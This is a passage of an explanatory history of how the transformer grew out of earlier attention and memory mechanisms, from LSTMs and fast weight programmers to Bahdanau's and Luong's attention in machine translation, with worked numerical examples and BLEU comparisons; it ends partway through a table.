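# How the transformer grew out of earlier attention and memory mechanisms

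## What the transformer is and what came before it

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers at Google published in June 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). They built it to translate between languages, and nearly all large language models now use it. A transformer takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and relates all the items to one another at once, whereas the networks it displaced processed them one at a time. Attention is an operation that averages stored vectors, giving more weight to those that better match a query vector. Gundersen points out in *A History of Large Language Models* that the 2017 team did not invent attention. It is harder to say how much else in the design was new, since that depends on what earlier neural networks for language looked like.

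### Words as vectors, and how a network learns

A neural network computes with numbers, so each word has to enter it as a vector, an ordered list of numbers. In a University of Washington lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show a vector of eight numbers for "jacket", beginning 0.286, 0.792, −0.177. Working systems use longer vectors; the standard transformer of 2017 had 512 numbers per word. Words from similar contexts, such as "jacket", "coat" and "sweater", have similar vectors, though no single number in a vector needs to mean anything. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, or inner product, which is found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The dot product of (1, 2) and (3, 1) is 3 + 2 = 5, while that of (1, 2) and (−3, 1) is −3 + 2 = −1, a poorer match. Differences between vectors can carry meaning too. Mikolov and colleagues (2013), in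 *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, recount that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the one for "Woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Queen".

Networks learn these numbers from text. Gundersen traces the practice to a 2003 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, whose network learned its word vectors while learning to predict the next word. Most language models of the time counted short sequences of words, so they had little evidence about sequences they hadn't seen. Word vectors reduce this problem. If the vectors for "dog" and "cat" are close together, a network trained on "The cat is walking on the sidewalk" will also assign a fairly high probability to the same sentence about a dog.

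A network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, to reduce a measure of error called the loss. For next-word prediction, *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Gradient descent calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. Lecture slides from Wellesley College compare this to getting to the bottom of a canyon by repeatedly finding the steepest way down and taking it. For neural networks, the method is not guaranteed to reach the lowest possible loss. It also requires outputs that change smoothly with the weights, which is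 one reason designers prefer soft weightings to yes-or-no choices.

The softmax function supplies such a weighting. It turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, the powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The highest score gets the largest weight, but the others still get some. If the three scores are multiplied by ten, the first gets more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, so scaling up the scores brings the function closer to selecting only the highest. Language models use the softmax to turn a score for each word in the vocabulary into a probability, and attention uses it to turn match scores into weights.

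### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

Sentences vary in length, whereas an ordinary neural network takes an input of fixed size. A recurrent network gets round this by reading one word at a time and carrying along a hidden state, a vector that serves as a running summary. In Jurafsky and Martin's notation the step is

hₜ = g(U hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

where xₜ is the vector of the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state left by the previous step, U and W are tables of learned weights, and g is a simple non-linear function. To predict the next word, the network multiplies hₜ by a third table of weights and applies a softmax. The same tables serve at every step, so a sentence of five words and one of fifty go through the same machinery, and in principle the hidden state can hold information from the very first word.

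In practice, plain recurrent networks learned such long connections badly. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explained why, building on Hochreiter's 1991 analysis. During training, the error at the end of a sequence travels back through every step to show how the early steps contributed to it, and each step multiplies the signal by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal is left after a hundred steps, and the network learns nothing about distant events in any reasonable time. If the factor is 1.1, the signal grows nearly 14,000-fold over the same number of steps, and the weights may swing wildly.

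Their remedy was the long short-term memory, or LSTM. Its memory cell passes its content on to itself with a weight fixed at exactly 1, so an error travelling back through the cell neither shrinks nor grows. To make the cell selective, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added gates, which are small learned units whose output scales what passes through. An input gate controls how much new information enters the cell, and an output gate controls how much of its content reaches the rest of the network. On artificial tasks, the LSTM learned to connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. The version in general use also has a forget gate, which, according to IEEE's *Long Short Term Memory*, controls how much of the old content the cell retains.

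### Translation through a single vector

Translation adds a difficulty, since the output differs from the input in length and often in word order. By 2014 several groups had settled on using one network, the encoder, to read the source sentence and a second, the decoder, to write the translation. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which the encoder is a recurrent network whose last hidden state becomes a summary, c, of the whole input. The decoder is another recurrent network, which computes its new state at each step from c, its previous state and the word it has just produced. A softmax over the vocabulary then gives the next word. Gradient descent trains the two networks together on pairs of texts. Cho and colleagues also replaced the LSTM with a simpler unit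 that has only two gates, and reported that they could get no meaningful result without any gates.

Translation researchers score such systems with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. It calculates what share of the system's single words, and of its two-, three- and four-word sequences, also appear in the human version. If the human wrote "the cat sat on the mat" and the system wrote "the cat is on the mat", the matches are five of the six words, three of the five pairs, one of the four triples and none of the three four-word sequences. BLEU combines the four shares over a whole test set and deducts for translations that are too short. It is a rough measure, because a good translation in different words scores badly.

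Cho and colleagues used their network to rate candidate phrases inside Moses, a conventional system that assembles translations from a large table of phrase pairs, and the BLEU score rose from 33.30 to 33.87. In *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) had the networks produce the whole translation. Their encoder and decoder were LSTMs with four layers each, and they represented each sentence, whatever its length, as 8,000 numbers. Five such models working together scored 34.8 from English to French, against 33.3 for the conventional system. The best system in that year's competition scored 37.0 by the same script but was listed at 35.8 on the organisers' site, so a one-point gap between two papers means little unless both scores were calculated in the same way.

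A single one of these LSTM models scored 25.9 with the source sentence in its normal order and 30.6 with it reversed. Sutskever and colleagues had no complete explanation, but they suspected that reversal helped because it put the first words of the source close to the first words of the translation, which gave gradient descent some short connections to start from.

The trick hints at a weakness in the arrangement, which has to fit everything the decoder receives about the source into one vector of fixed length. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) tested how a network with a recurrent encoder of 1,000 hidden units handled long sentences. Over all sentences, the network scored 13.9 and Moses 33.3. On sentences of 10 to 20 words, the gap was much smaller, with the network at 21.0 and Moses at 32.0. One of the long sentences was about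 how a state could balance access to licensed marijuana with a ban on cannabis businesses near schools and playgrounds. The network's French translation was about the rights of the child within the limits of a blood-collection business. The team wrote that the most obvious explanation was that the vector lacked the capacity for a long and complicated sentence, so some topics were dropped to make room for others.

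That was a hypothesis, and the evidence for it was mixed. The team had trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, which alone could explain poor results on longer ones. Sutskever and colleagues, who used a vector eight times as long and reversed the word order of the source sentences, saw no particular trouble with long sentences. Two responses appeared in September 2014. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) kept the single vector and proposed cutting long sentences into short clauses that the network could translate with confidence. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, dropped the single vector and introduced attention to machine translation.

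Recurrent networks also had to process a sequence one step at a time, a limit that a larger vector could not remove. Computing step 20 requires the hidden state from step 19, so a computer cannot work on both at once, however many processors it has. Sutskever and colleagues put each layer of their LSTM on its own graphics processor and used four more for the softmax. With eight processors, training ran less than four times as fast as with one (6,300 words per second instead of 1,700) and still took about ten days. Vaswani and colleagues called this sequential computation the fundamental constraint on recurrent models.

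### The 2017 design in outline

The transformer does away with step-by-step reading. Uszkoreit (2017), one of its eight designers, explains this in *Transformer* with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to carry "bank" through every word up to "river" before it can tell which kind of bank the writer means. In a transformer's attention step, the network compares "bank" directly with each of the other words, gives each a score, and forms a weighted average of their vectors in which "river" can count heavily. The result then goes through a small ordinary network, which produces a new vector for "bank" that reflects the riverside meaning. The same happens for all the words of the sentence in parallel. These two steps make up one layer, and the 2017 encoder stacks six such layers, each working on the vectors from the one below. A decoder, also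 with six layers, still produces the translation one word at a time, using both the words so far and the encoder's final vectors.

The largest version scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German and 41.8 from English to French, after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. Most of the rise in the French score from 34.8 in 2014 came before the transformer. The best earlier single model that Vaswani and colleagues list had already reached 40.6, so the transformer added a little over one point. In German it gained about two points on the best earlier combination of models. The reduction in computation was more striking. A smaller transformer also beat that German combination, with 27.3, and took less than a twentieth of the computation to train.

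### A leap or a recombination

Was the transformer a conceptual leap, or a recombination that an automated researcher could have found? An automated researcher is an AI system that chooses ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and decides what to try next. The question matters in practice because some people in the field want AI to help find the transformer's successor. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, betting that there is another architecture as far ahead of transformers as transformers were of LSTMs, and that AI can help find it. Sakana AI (2026), a Japanese company whose technology chief, Llion Jones, is another of the transformer's eight designers, is less sure how to find a successor. It calls AI that improves itself a natural option, but it has also set up a group for free, speculative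 research. Jones believes the transformer's success has stifled the kind of freedom that produced it.

A recombination joins parts that others have published, in ways that a competent reader of the literature might try. The translation models of 2014 are a fair example. Kalchbrenner and Blunsom had turned whole sentences into vectors in 2013 with a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words, and using an LSTM instead was a natural next step for a well-read researcher. A conceptual leap requires someone to drop an assumption or add an idea that the literature did not supply.

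A design can mix new and borrowed ideas. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber noted that the LSTM's memory cell, which looks new, was similar to a 1992 system by Mozer, and others had used multiplying units before them. A design can also consist entirely of borrowed parts and still rest on a new decision. For the transformer, the obvious candidate is the decision to leave out recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues believed theirs was the first model to turn one sequence into another by relying entirely on self-attention, which relates the positions of a text to one another, without recurrence or convolution. But they also cite convolutional translation models that had already given up recurrence, and acknowledge a few earlier uses of attention without a recurrent network. How new the decision was therefore depends largely on how far the literature had gone towards it by June 2017.

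Calling an idea a recombination or a dropped assumption also doesn't establish how hard it would be for a machine to find. A recombination may be very hard to find if the parts fit together in millions of ways, and a program that deletes components at random and scores what remains may easily drop an assumption.

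## Early forms of attention, 1991 to 2013

A recurrent network with 100 hidden units stores its memory of a sequence in 100 numbers. Its 10,000 weights between those units stay fixed once training ends. In the 1980s several researchers proposed letting weights hold short-term memories too. *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories* (Hinton and Plaut, 1987) gave every connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decays towards zero. When later learning had blurred a set of old associations, rehearsing a few of them restored the whole set. The same procedure trained both sets of weights, at different rates, and no network had yet learned what to write into its fast weights.

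### A network that writes another network's weights

*Learning Temporary Variable Binding with Dynamic Links* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a system in which a slow network learns to change the weights of a fast network. At each step of a sequence, the slow network reads the input and outputs the weight changes, and the fast network produces the system's answer. Gradient descent trains only the slow network. The fast network serves as the memory, since its response to an input depends on the weight changes made so far. Schmidhuber acknowledged that Möller and Thrun had published essentially the same update formula in 1990. His paper added an exact way to calculate gradients for it when inputs and outputs change over time.

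In the simplest arrangement, the slow network has one output for every fast weight, or 10,000 outputs for a fast network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs. Schmidhuber therefore offered an alternative with one output per unit, 200 in all, in two groups called FROM and TO. The weight between two units changes by the FROM output for the first multiplied by the TO output for the second. In today's terms, the FROM outputs form a key vector, and the TO outputs form the value vector that the network stores under that key.

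Klaus Bergner, a student in Munich, tested the system on two small tasks. In the first, the network saw a random stream of events A, B and C and had to switch its output on at the first B after an A, however long the gap. It learned this within 300 steps when the slow network controlled each weight directly, and within 800 steps with the FROM and TO units. In the second, it had to remember which of three slots a driver had parked in while irrelevant inputs flickered on and off. This took up to 6,000 steps with direct control of each weight. The fast network had three weights in each task. Only the first task tested the FROM and TO scheme, which is the basis for the later link to transformers.

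The following year, Schmidhuber (1992) presented the method in a journal article, *Learning to Control Fast-Weight Memories*, as an alternative to recurrent networks. He claimed the advantage that a single weight might store what otherwise takes a whole unit.

### Reading as a weighted sum

In 1991 the current input also served as the query, and a squashing function kept each fast weight between 0 and 1. Without the squashing, and with a separate learned query, the FROM and TO scheme becomes a very simple memory. To store a value v under a key k, the slow network adds their outer product v kᵀ to the table of fast weights W. The outer product is a table in which the entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of v times the b-th number of k. To read the memory, the system multiplies W by the query q. If W starts at zero, then after n steps

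W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

W q = v₁(k₁ · q) + v₂(k₂ · q) + … + vₙ(kₙ · q)

The second line is a sum of the stored values, each weighted by the dot product of its key with the query. That is attention, except that the weights may be negative and need not add up to 1.

Suppose the memory stores the value (4, 2) under the key (1, 0), and the value (1, 5) under the key (0, 1). The rows of W are then (4, 1) and (2, 5). A query of (1, 0), identical to the first key, returns the first value, (4, 2). A query of (0.9, 0.1) returns (3.7, 2.3), which is 0.9 times the first value plus 0.1 times the second. The result is the same as if the system had compared the query with each key and weighted the values accordingly, although it keeps only the four numbers in W and never makes that comparison.

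Steinbuch had described a memory made of outer products in 1961, and Kohonen another in 1972. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, point out that those systems used a fixed rule to associate patterns supplied from outside, whereas the slow network in the 1991 design learned to generate its own keys and values. The 1991 design was thus largely a recombination of fast weights, associative memory and gradient descent, with a new training procedure.

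### The equivalence with linear attention

The main result of the 2021 paper concerns self-attention as language models use it, where each position in a text looks at itself and the positions before it. The model multiplies the vector at each position by three learned tables to get a query, a key and a value. A softmax then turns the dot products of the query with the keys into weights, so each key counts in proportion to exp(k · q). "Linear" versions replace the exponential with φ(k) · φ(q), where φ is some function that turns a vector into a list of positive numbers. The output at a position is then

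y = W φ(q) / (z · φ(q)), where W = Σ vᵢ φ(kᵢ)ᵀ and z = Σ φ(kᵢ)

W and z are running totals, so the model can update them at each step and discard the old keys and values. The computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, which is why the model is called a linear transformer. It is the same as the fast weight memory with φ applied to keys and queries, except that it divides by z · φ(q) to make the attention weights add up to 1. Schlag and colleagues concluded that the core of a linear transformer is a fast weight programmer, their name for a network that learns to set another network's weights.

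Much of the algebra was in print before 2021. In *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a primer for neuroscientists, Irie and Gershman (2025) credit Katharopoulos and colleagues with deriving the step-by-step form of the linear transformer in 2020. Irie and Gershman found the same derivation in a 2016 paper by Ba and colleagues, which linked a recurrent version of fast weights to attention a year before the transformer appeared. They trace the underlying mathematics to 1964 work on kernel machines. They also report that later models do well without the normalisation, so the one formal difference matters little in practice. Irie also co-wrote the 2021 paper, but the derivation is short enough to check by hand.

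Viewing linear attention as a fast weight memory also shows that its capacity is limited. A query returns a stored value without error only if its dot product with every other key is zero, which requires the keys to be at right angles to one another. A space of d dimensions has room for at most d such keys, so a memory that stores more than d associations will make errors when reading them back. The two pairs in the example above already use both dimensions. If the system adds the value (3, 0) under the key (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) returns (5.8, 2) instead of (4, 2), because the dot product of the new key and the query is 0.6.

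Texts are often longer than d, so Schlag and colleagues changed the writing rule. Their model first looks up the memory's current value for the new key, then writes only a learned fraction of the difference between that value and the new one. This lets it correct or replace old entries, though the memory's fixed size still limits how much it can hold. According to Irie and Gershman, the corrected rule has consistently beaten the purely additive one in language modelling and several other kinds of task.

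### What the softmax adds

With the same three pairs and the query (1, 0), the scores are 1, 0 and 0.6. If the network makes the query ten times as long, the additive memory returns ten times the same mixture, (58, 20), and normalising by the sum of the scores gives (3.6, 1.3) for both queries. A softmax over the new scores of 10, 0 and 6, however, puts 98 per cent of the weight on the first pair and returns (3.98, 1.96), very nearly the stored value. A network with a softmax can therefore pick out one item among many even when the keys overlap, and it can learn how sharply to do so by adjusting the length of its queries and keys.

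Irie and Gershman regard this sharp discrimination as the softmax's main contribution. Without it, they argue, a model that stores every key and value separately is no more powerful than one with a single table of fixed size. However, the exponential of k · q cannot be written as a dot product of two finite vectors, one computed from the key and the other from the query, so no running total can replace the stored pairs. The model has to keep them all and compare each new query with every key, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. Several groups have tried choices of φ that approximate the exponential, but the approximation is exact only with infinitely long vectors. In practice, the plain linear transformer performs much worse than the standard one.

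Mathematically, the 1991 memory differs from the transformer's attention by one function. But adding that function meant giving up the efficiency that fast weights were meant to provide. Schmidhuber has since said that no journal in 1991 would have accepted a network whose computation grew with the square of the input length.

### The priority dispute

Schmidhuber now goes further, calling the fast weight network of March 1991 "the first Transformer variant" in a 2026 version of *Deep Learning* (2020), his history of the Munich group's work in 1990 and 1991. He also notes there that a 1993 paper on a recurrent extension already used the phrase "internal spotlights of attention". Analytics India Magazine quotes his complaint that Vaswani, the first-named author of the transformer paper, did not mention this work. The claim seems to have taken its present form around the time the equivalence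 paper came out, since two months earlier Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, presented the same work as networks that program other networks, without mentioning transformers.

Turing Post's *Who came up with the term "attention"?* accepts that the ideas were very similar but says that Schmidhuber did not make them work, and finds no evidence that they influenced the 2014 paper that introduced attention into translation. Bahdanau, who led that work, has said that the idea arose independently. Bengio, a co-author, named a different predecessor, Larochelle and Hinton's 2010 work on attending to parts of an image. Turing Post also observes that the word "attention" does not occur in the 1992 paper, but this settles little, since a mechanism can exist before it gets its later name. The criticism that Schmidhuber did not make the ideas work is too harsh for the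 two small tasks, which the system learned, but fair for language, on which neither paper reports a test.

*Five Months in Munich*, by akmaier, is more sympathetic. It responds to a retrospective that Schmidhuber published in June 2026 with a preface by David Ha of Sakana AI, and argues that the mathematics of linear attention was present in the early 1990s and that later authors should cite it. It credits the 2017 team instead with a particular combination of attention, information about word order, normalisation and training methods that ran well on the available hardware.

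The algebra supports Schmidhuber's claim only for a simplified form of self-attention, not for the rest of the transformer. Irie and Gershman note that researchers who use fast weights in language models today typically substitute them for self-attention and keep the transformer's other parts. The 1991 system had three fast weights and no softmax, so calling it a transformer stretches the term.

Whether Schmidhuber influenced Bahdanau or Vaswani matters for credit, but it matters less for whether a machine could have found the transformer. An automated researcher with access to the literature could have read the 1992 paper whether or not Bahdanau or Vaswani had, but it would have had no reason to pick that paper out. The results on two toy problems gave little sign that the method would be useful for language, and the formula's importance became clear only after attention had succeeded by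 another route.

### A window that slides along the text

By 2013 a different form of attention was working on real data. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) describes a network that writes any given text in realistic handwriting by predicting the movements of a pen one point at a time. The pen trace has about 25 points per character, but the number varies with the letter, the writer and the speed, and the training data did not mark which points belonged to which letter. Graves first tried using separate recurrent networks to read the text and the trace, with discouraging results. He succeeded with a single LSTM network that received, at every step, a blend of the letters near its current place in the text.

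Graves called this blend a soft window. The weight of the letter at position u, at time t, is a sum of bell-shaped curves:

φ(t, u) = Σ α exp(−β (κ − u)²)

κ sets each curve's position along the text, β sets how narrow the curve is, and α sets how much it counts. The network recomputes all three at every step. For the word "cat" and a single curve with α and β equal to 1, the letter "a" has a weight of 1 when κ is 2, and "c" and "t" have 0.37 each. When κ reaches 2.5, "a" and "t" both have 0.78 and "c" has 0.11. The weights do not have to add up to 1, but they change smoothly with κ, so gradient descent could train the network to align the pen's movements with the text without anyone labelling the letters.

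The network outputs the distance κ moves from its previous position, and an exponential makes that distance positive, so each curve can only move forward. Graves found these relative steps essential for aligning the text with the pen trace. The system stops once the window's weight is greatest at the position just past the last letter.

The full network had three layers of 400 LSTM cells, ten curves and about 3.7 million weights. Its squared error per point was 0.23, compared with 0.41 for the best network that wrote without being given a text. Graves attributed much of the improvement to the ends of strokes, where knowing the next letter helps. He measured these errors on the same data he used to decide when to stop training, so they may be slightly too low. In informal trials during talks, people could not tell at least some of the samples from real handwriting. Other samples had missing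 or garbled letters, apparently because the network had lost its place in the text.

Graves's window weights each letter by its position in the text, regardless of which letter it is. In a fast weight memory, as in the transformer, the weight instead depends on how well the content of a key matches the query. Position is enough for handwriting, because the pen forms the letters in the order they appear in the text. Translation can require a different word order. German, for example, often puts a verb at the end of a clause where English needs it near the beginning, so a translator has to jump ahead to the verb and then go back for the words in between. Graves's window only moves forward, so it cannot return to a word it has passed.

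## Attention in machine translation, 2014 to 2017

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio introduced their form of attention in September 2014 in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*. The decoder assigns new weights to all the source words before it produces each word of the translation, so attention can move backwards as well as forwards through the source sentence. The weights depend on the content of the vectors being compared, not directly on position.

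### How the decoder finds a word

The encoder has two recurrent networks. One reads the source sentence from the first word to the last, the other from the last to the first, and each produces a hidden state of 1,000 numbers at every word. Joining the two states gives each word a vector of 2,000 numbers, called its annotation. A recurrent network represents recent inputs best, so an annotation mainly describes its own word and the nearby words on both sides. The encoder keeps all the annotations, so for a 30-word sentence the decoder can draw on 60,000 numbers, compared with 1,000 in the version without attention.

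Before writing word i of the translation, the decoder compares its current state, sᵢ₋₁, with the annotation hⱼ of each source word j:

eᵢⱼ = v · tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

The first line is a small neural network with one hidden layer. W and U are tables of learned weights, v is a learned vector, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Researchers call this additive attention because it adds a term for the decoder's state to a term for the source word. The second line is a softmax over the source words. The third gives the context vector, a weighted average of the annotations, which the decoder uses to compute its next state and next word. In today's terms, the decoder's state is the query, and each annotation serves as both key and value.

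Suppose the network is translating "the white house" as "la maison blanche", with only two hidden units in the scoring network and v equal to (2, 2). Suppose also that U h is (0, 0) for "the", (0, 2) for "white" and (2, 0) for "house", and that W s is (−1, 1) after the decoder writes "la". For "house", W s + U h is then (1, 1). The tanh of 1 is 0.762, so the score is 2 × 0.762 + 2 × 0.762, or 3.05. "White" scores 0.47 and "the" scores 0. The softmax gives "house" a weight of 0.89, "white" 0.07 and "the" 0.04, so the context vector is mostly the annotation of "house", and the decoder can write "maison". If W s then changes to (1, −1), "white" and "house" swap weights. The largest weight moves back one word to "white", and the decoder can write "blanche".

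The tanh is essential because, without it, the decoder's state would add the same amount to every word's score. This would not change the softmax's output, so the weights would be the same at every step of the translation.

As with Graves's window, gradient descent can train the scoring network together with the rest of the model, so nobody has to mark which French word corresponds to which English one. The method computes one score for every pair of a source word and a translated word, or 900 scores for a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this much computation acceptable for sentences of 15 to 40 words but warned that it might limit the method on other tasks.

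### Testing the bottleneck

To test whether the single fixed-length vector was a bottleneck, the team trained networks with and without attention to translate from English to French, once on sentences of up to 30 words and once on sentences of up to 50. Each network trained for about five days on one graphics processor. One network with attention continued for ten and a half days in all. The BLEU scores were:

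| System | All test sentences | Sentences without unknown words |
|---|---|---|
| No attention, up to 30 words | 13.93 | 24.19 |
| Attention, up to 30 words | 21.50 | 31.44 |
| No attention, up to 50 words | 17.82 | 26.71 |
| Attention, up to 50 words | 26.75 | 34.16 |
| Attention, up to 50 words, longer training | 28.45 | 36.15 |
| Moses (conventional system) | 33.30 | 35.63 |

Training on short sentences was part of the problem in the earlier test, since training on longer ones added 3.9 points without attention. Attention added more, 7.6 points with the shorter training sentences and 8.9 with the longer ones. A network with attention trained on sentences of at most 30 words beat one without attention trained on sentences of up to 50. The 50-word network with attention also outperformed the one without it after fewer passes through the training data, 2.2 compared with 4.5, in almost the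 same number of hours.

Without attention, the translation score dropped sharply as sentences got longer. The network with attention that was trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline, even on sentences of 50 words or more. One test sentence described Disney's wish to build relationships with audiences "via digital platforms that are becoming ever more important". The network with attention translated it correctly, but the other network's translation went wrong after about 30 words and referred to digital readers who were becoming more complex.

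Moses still scored almost five points higher over all sentences. Much of that gap came from the networks' vocabulary, which was limited to the 30,000 most frequent words of each language. On sentences without unknown words, the network trained longest scored slightly higher than Moses, even though Moses was also trained on a separate collection of 418 million words. Meanwhile, a larger LSTM network without attention, built by Sutskever and colleagues at Google, had reached 30.6, so a reader comparing only overall scores in 2014 could have concluded that size mattered more than attention.

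The experiment also changed two things at once, because only the networks with attention had a two-way encoder. Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, later varied them separately, translating from English to German. The standard model scored 21.78, and replacing its two-way encoder with a one-way encoder of two layers lowered the score by 0.8 points. Attention clearly accounted for most of the gain, since removing it lowered the score to 9.98, or to 11.57 when the decoder received a fixed summary at every step.

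Britz and colleagues were less sure that attention worked by giving the decoder a better memory. They noticed that the decoder's states received much larger corrections during training when the model had attention, and suggested that it acts more like a "weighted skip connection", a shortcut for the training signal. With attention, an error in the translation can reach a source word's annotation directly, without passing back through every step in between. They were surprised that the model with the fixed summary did so badly, since it had access to the source at every step. But the limited size of that summary, which was still a single vector, would explain the result just as well. The word-reversal trick of 2014 supports the shortcut explanation, because it brought some source words closer to their translations without enlarging the vector. The two explanations are compatible, and neither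 team ran an experiment to distinguish them.

### Two cursors, a diagonal and a search

In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in December 2024, Bahdanau described how the idea arose. Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?* quotes part of the email and paraphrases the rest. Bahdanau came to Bengio's lab as an intern and joined Cho on a translation project, though he was sceptical at first about representing sequences of words as vectors. After he was offered a PhD place, he looked for a way round the bottleneck.

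Bahdanau's first design had two cursors, one moving through the source sentence and the other through the translation. It was inspired by the RNN Transducer, an earlier model by Alex Graves, who had also devised the sliding window for handwriting. Bahdanau found the design impractical for translation and too complex to finish during his internship. He then made the two cursors move in step, so that the decoder always looked at the source position matching its own place in the translation. This hard-coded version worked, but he found it inelegant.

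The third idea was to let the decoder learn where to put the cursor. Bahdanau links this to middle-school English exercises, in which a pupil looks back and forth between the source text and its translation. He expressed the search as a softmax followed by a weighted average of the encoder's states, and he says "it worked great from the very first try". The team hurried to publish because they knew Sutskever's group at Google was ahead of them.

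Bahdanau called the design RNNSearch. Bengio added the term "attention" late in the work. Bahdanau recalled in an email ten years later that it was added in the conclusion, but Turing Post found the word only in a single passage on the fourth page, so the email is not reliable on every detail. Bengio explains the idea by comparison with human translators. A translator who read a whole French book and then wrote the English version from memory would forget details, so it helps to be able to look back at the French. To make this trainable, the lab gave the network a fixed amount of attention to divide among all the words, and after training most of it went to one or two places.

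### Three groups in one autumn

Two other groups published networks with a readable memory within weeks. Weston, Chopra and Bordes at Facebook submitted *Memory Networks* (2014) on 15 October, combining a network with a long-term memory that it can consult. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka at Google DeepMind followed on 20 October with *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), in which a network reads from its memory by much the same softmax-weighted average as Bahdanau's decoder. A 2016 blog post on the Facebook paper, *Memory Networks Weston et al. 2015*, judged that the two groups had worked independently and raised the question of whether the idea's time had come.

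Bahdanau likewise says that the weighted average emerged in Bengio's lab without influence from either of the other two groups. The dates support him, and Graves and colleagues do not cite his paper, although they do cite the translation paper that Sutskever's team published in the same month. However, two of the three discoveries drew on Graves's earlier work. Graves was developing that work further, while Bahdanau took his first design from one of Graves's models, and his paper discusses Graves's handwriting window as a similar approach. The three discoveries are therefore weaker evidence that the idea was inevitable than three wholly separate ones would be.

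In the email, Bahdanau calls attention a nearly obvious idea that became practical once graphics processors were fast enough. He considers it the natural way to give a network flexible connections, so that the input determines which parts communicate. His point about hardware is plausible, because his network needed 111 hours on one processor for its first good result. A machine ten times slower would have taken more than six weeks per attempt, and few researchers would have tried many variants at that speed.

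Attention seems obvious partly because of hindsight, since people forget the alternatives that looked equally reasonable at the time. Bahdanau needed three attempts to reach it, and the last came after a version that already worked. He, Cho and Bengio also co-wrote *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length*, so the people best placed to see attention as the answer were pursuing another solution at the same time. Sutskever's team, with far more computing power, also kept encoding each sentence as a single vector. Content-based weighting had been available in fast weight networks since 1991, yet nobody had applied it to translation.

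Still, the timing suggests that a capable researcher could have found the idea in 2014. Cho and colleagues had identified a specific fault, researchers could quickly test any remedy using BLEU, and the softmax, the weighted average and the bidirectional encoder had all been published. Attention seems to have been a recombination of existing parts that took good judgement about which problem to work on. Bahdanau admits he did not foresee that attention would become the core operation by which a network builds its representations. When he saw the transformer paper in 2017, he told his labmates that recurrent networks were dead.

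### Simpler ways to score a match

Attention soon spread to image captioning and speech recognition, while translation researchers looked for simpler versions. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) compared several scoring functions in a four-layer LSTM system. The simplest is the dot product of the decoder's state and the source word's state, s · h. It has no weights of its own, so the encoder and decoder must learn to produce states that match. The "general" version puts a learned matrix W between the two states, as in s · (W h). Both avoid the hidden layer and the tanh, and one matrix multiplication gives the scores for all the source words.

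From English to German, their system scored 14.0 BLEU without attention and 19.0 with their best version, before they dealt with unknown words. The first 2.8 points came from a crude method that computed the attention weights from the decoder's state alone, without using the source words, so the network could learn only which positions to favour. Passing the result of each attention step on to the next raised the score from 16.8 to 18.1. Replacing the crude weights with dot products added only another 0.5, so access to the source words improved BLEU more than better matching did.

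Matching did help the system find the right word. When it used its attention weights to replace unknown words in the translation, it gained 1.9 points with dot products and 1.2 with the crude method. Luong and colleagues also compared the source word that received the most weight with alignments that people had marked by hand. Their best single model had an alignment error of 0.34, close to the 0.32 of a program designed for alignment, although the network had not been trained to align words.

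That model used a 21-word window that moved along the source in step with the translation, much like Bahdanau's hard-coded diagonal, but it weighted the words inside the window by content. With the "general" score it reached 18.6 BLEU, the same as dot-product attention over the whole sentence. But a window that wide covers most of an ordinary sentence, and the model did not train well with plain dot products. The 19.0 BLEU score came from a system that predicted where to centre the window.

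The 2015 comparison did not settle whether dot products beat additive scoring. Luong and colleagues obtained poor results with their additive version, and acknowledged that a simplification of their own might be the reason. Britz and colleagues made a fairer comparison two years later, with four training runs for each setting. Their multiplicative score multiplies the decoder's state and the source word's state by separate learned tables before taking the dot product. The average BLEU scores depended on the length of the vectors compared:

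| Length of the vectors | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 22.03 | 22.23 |
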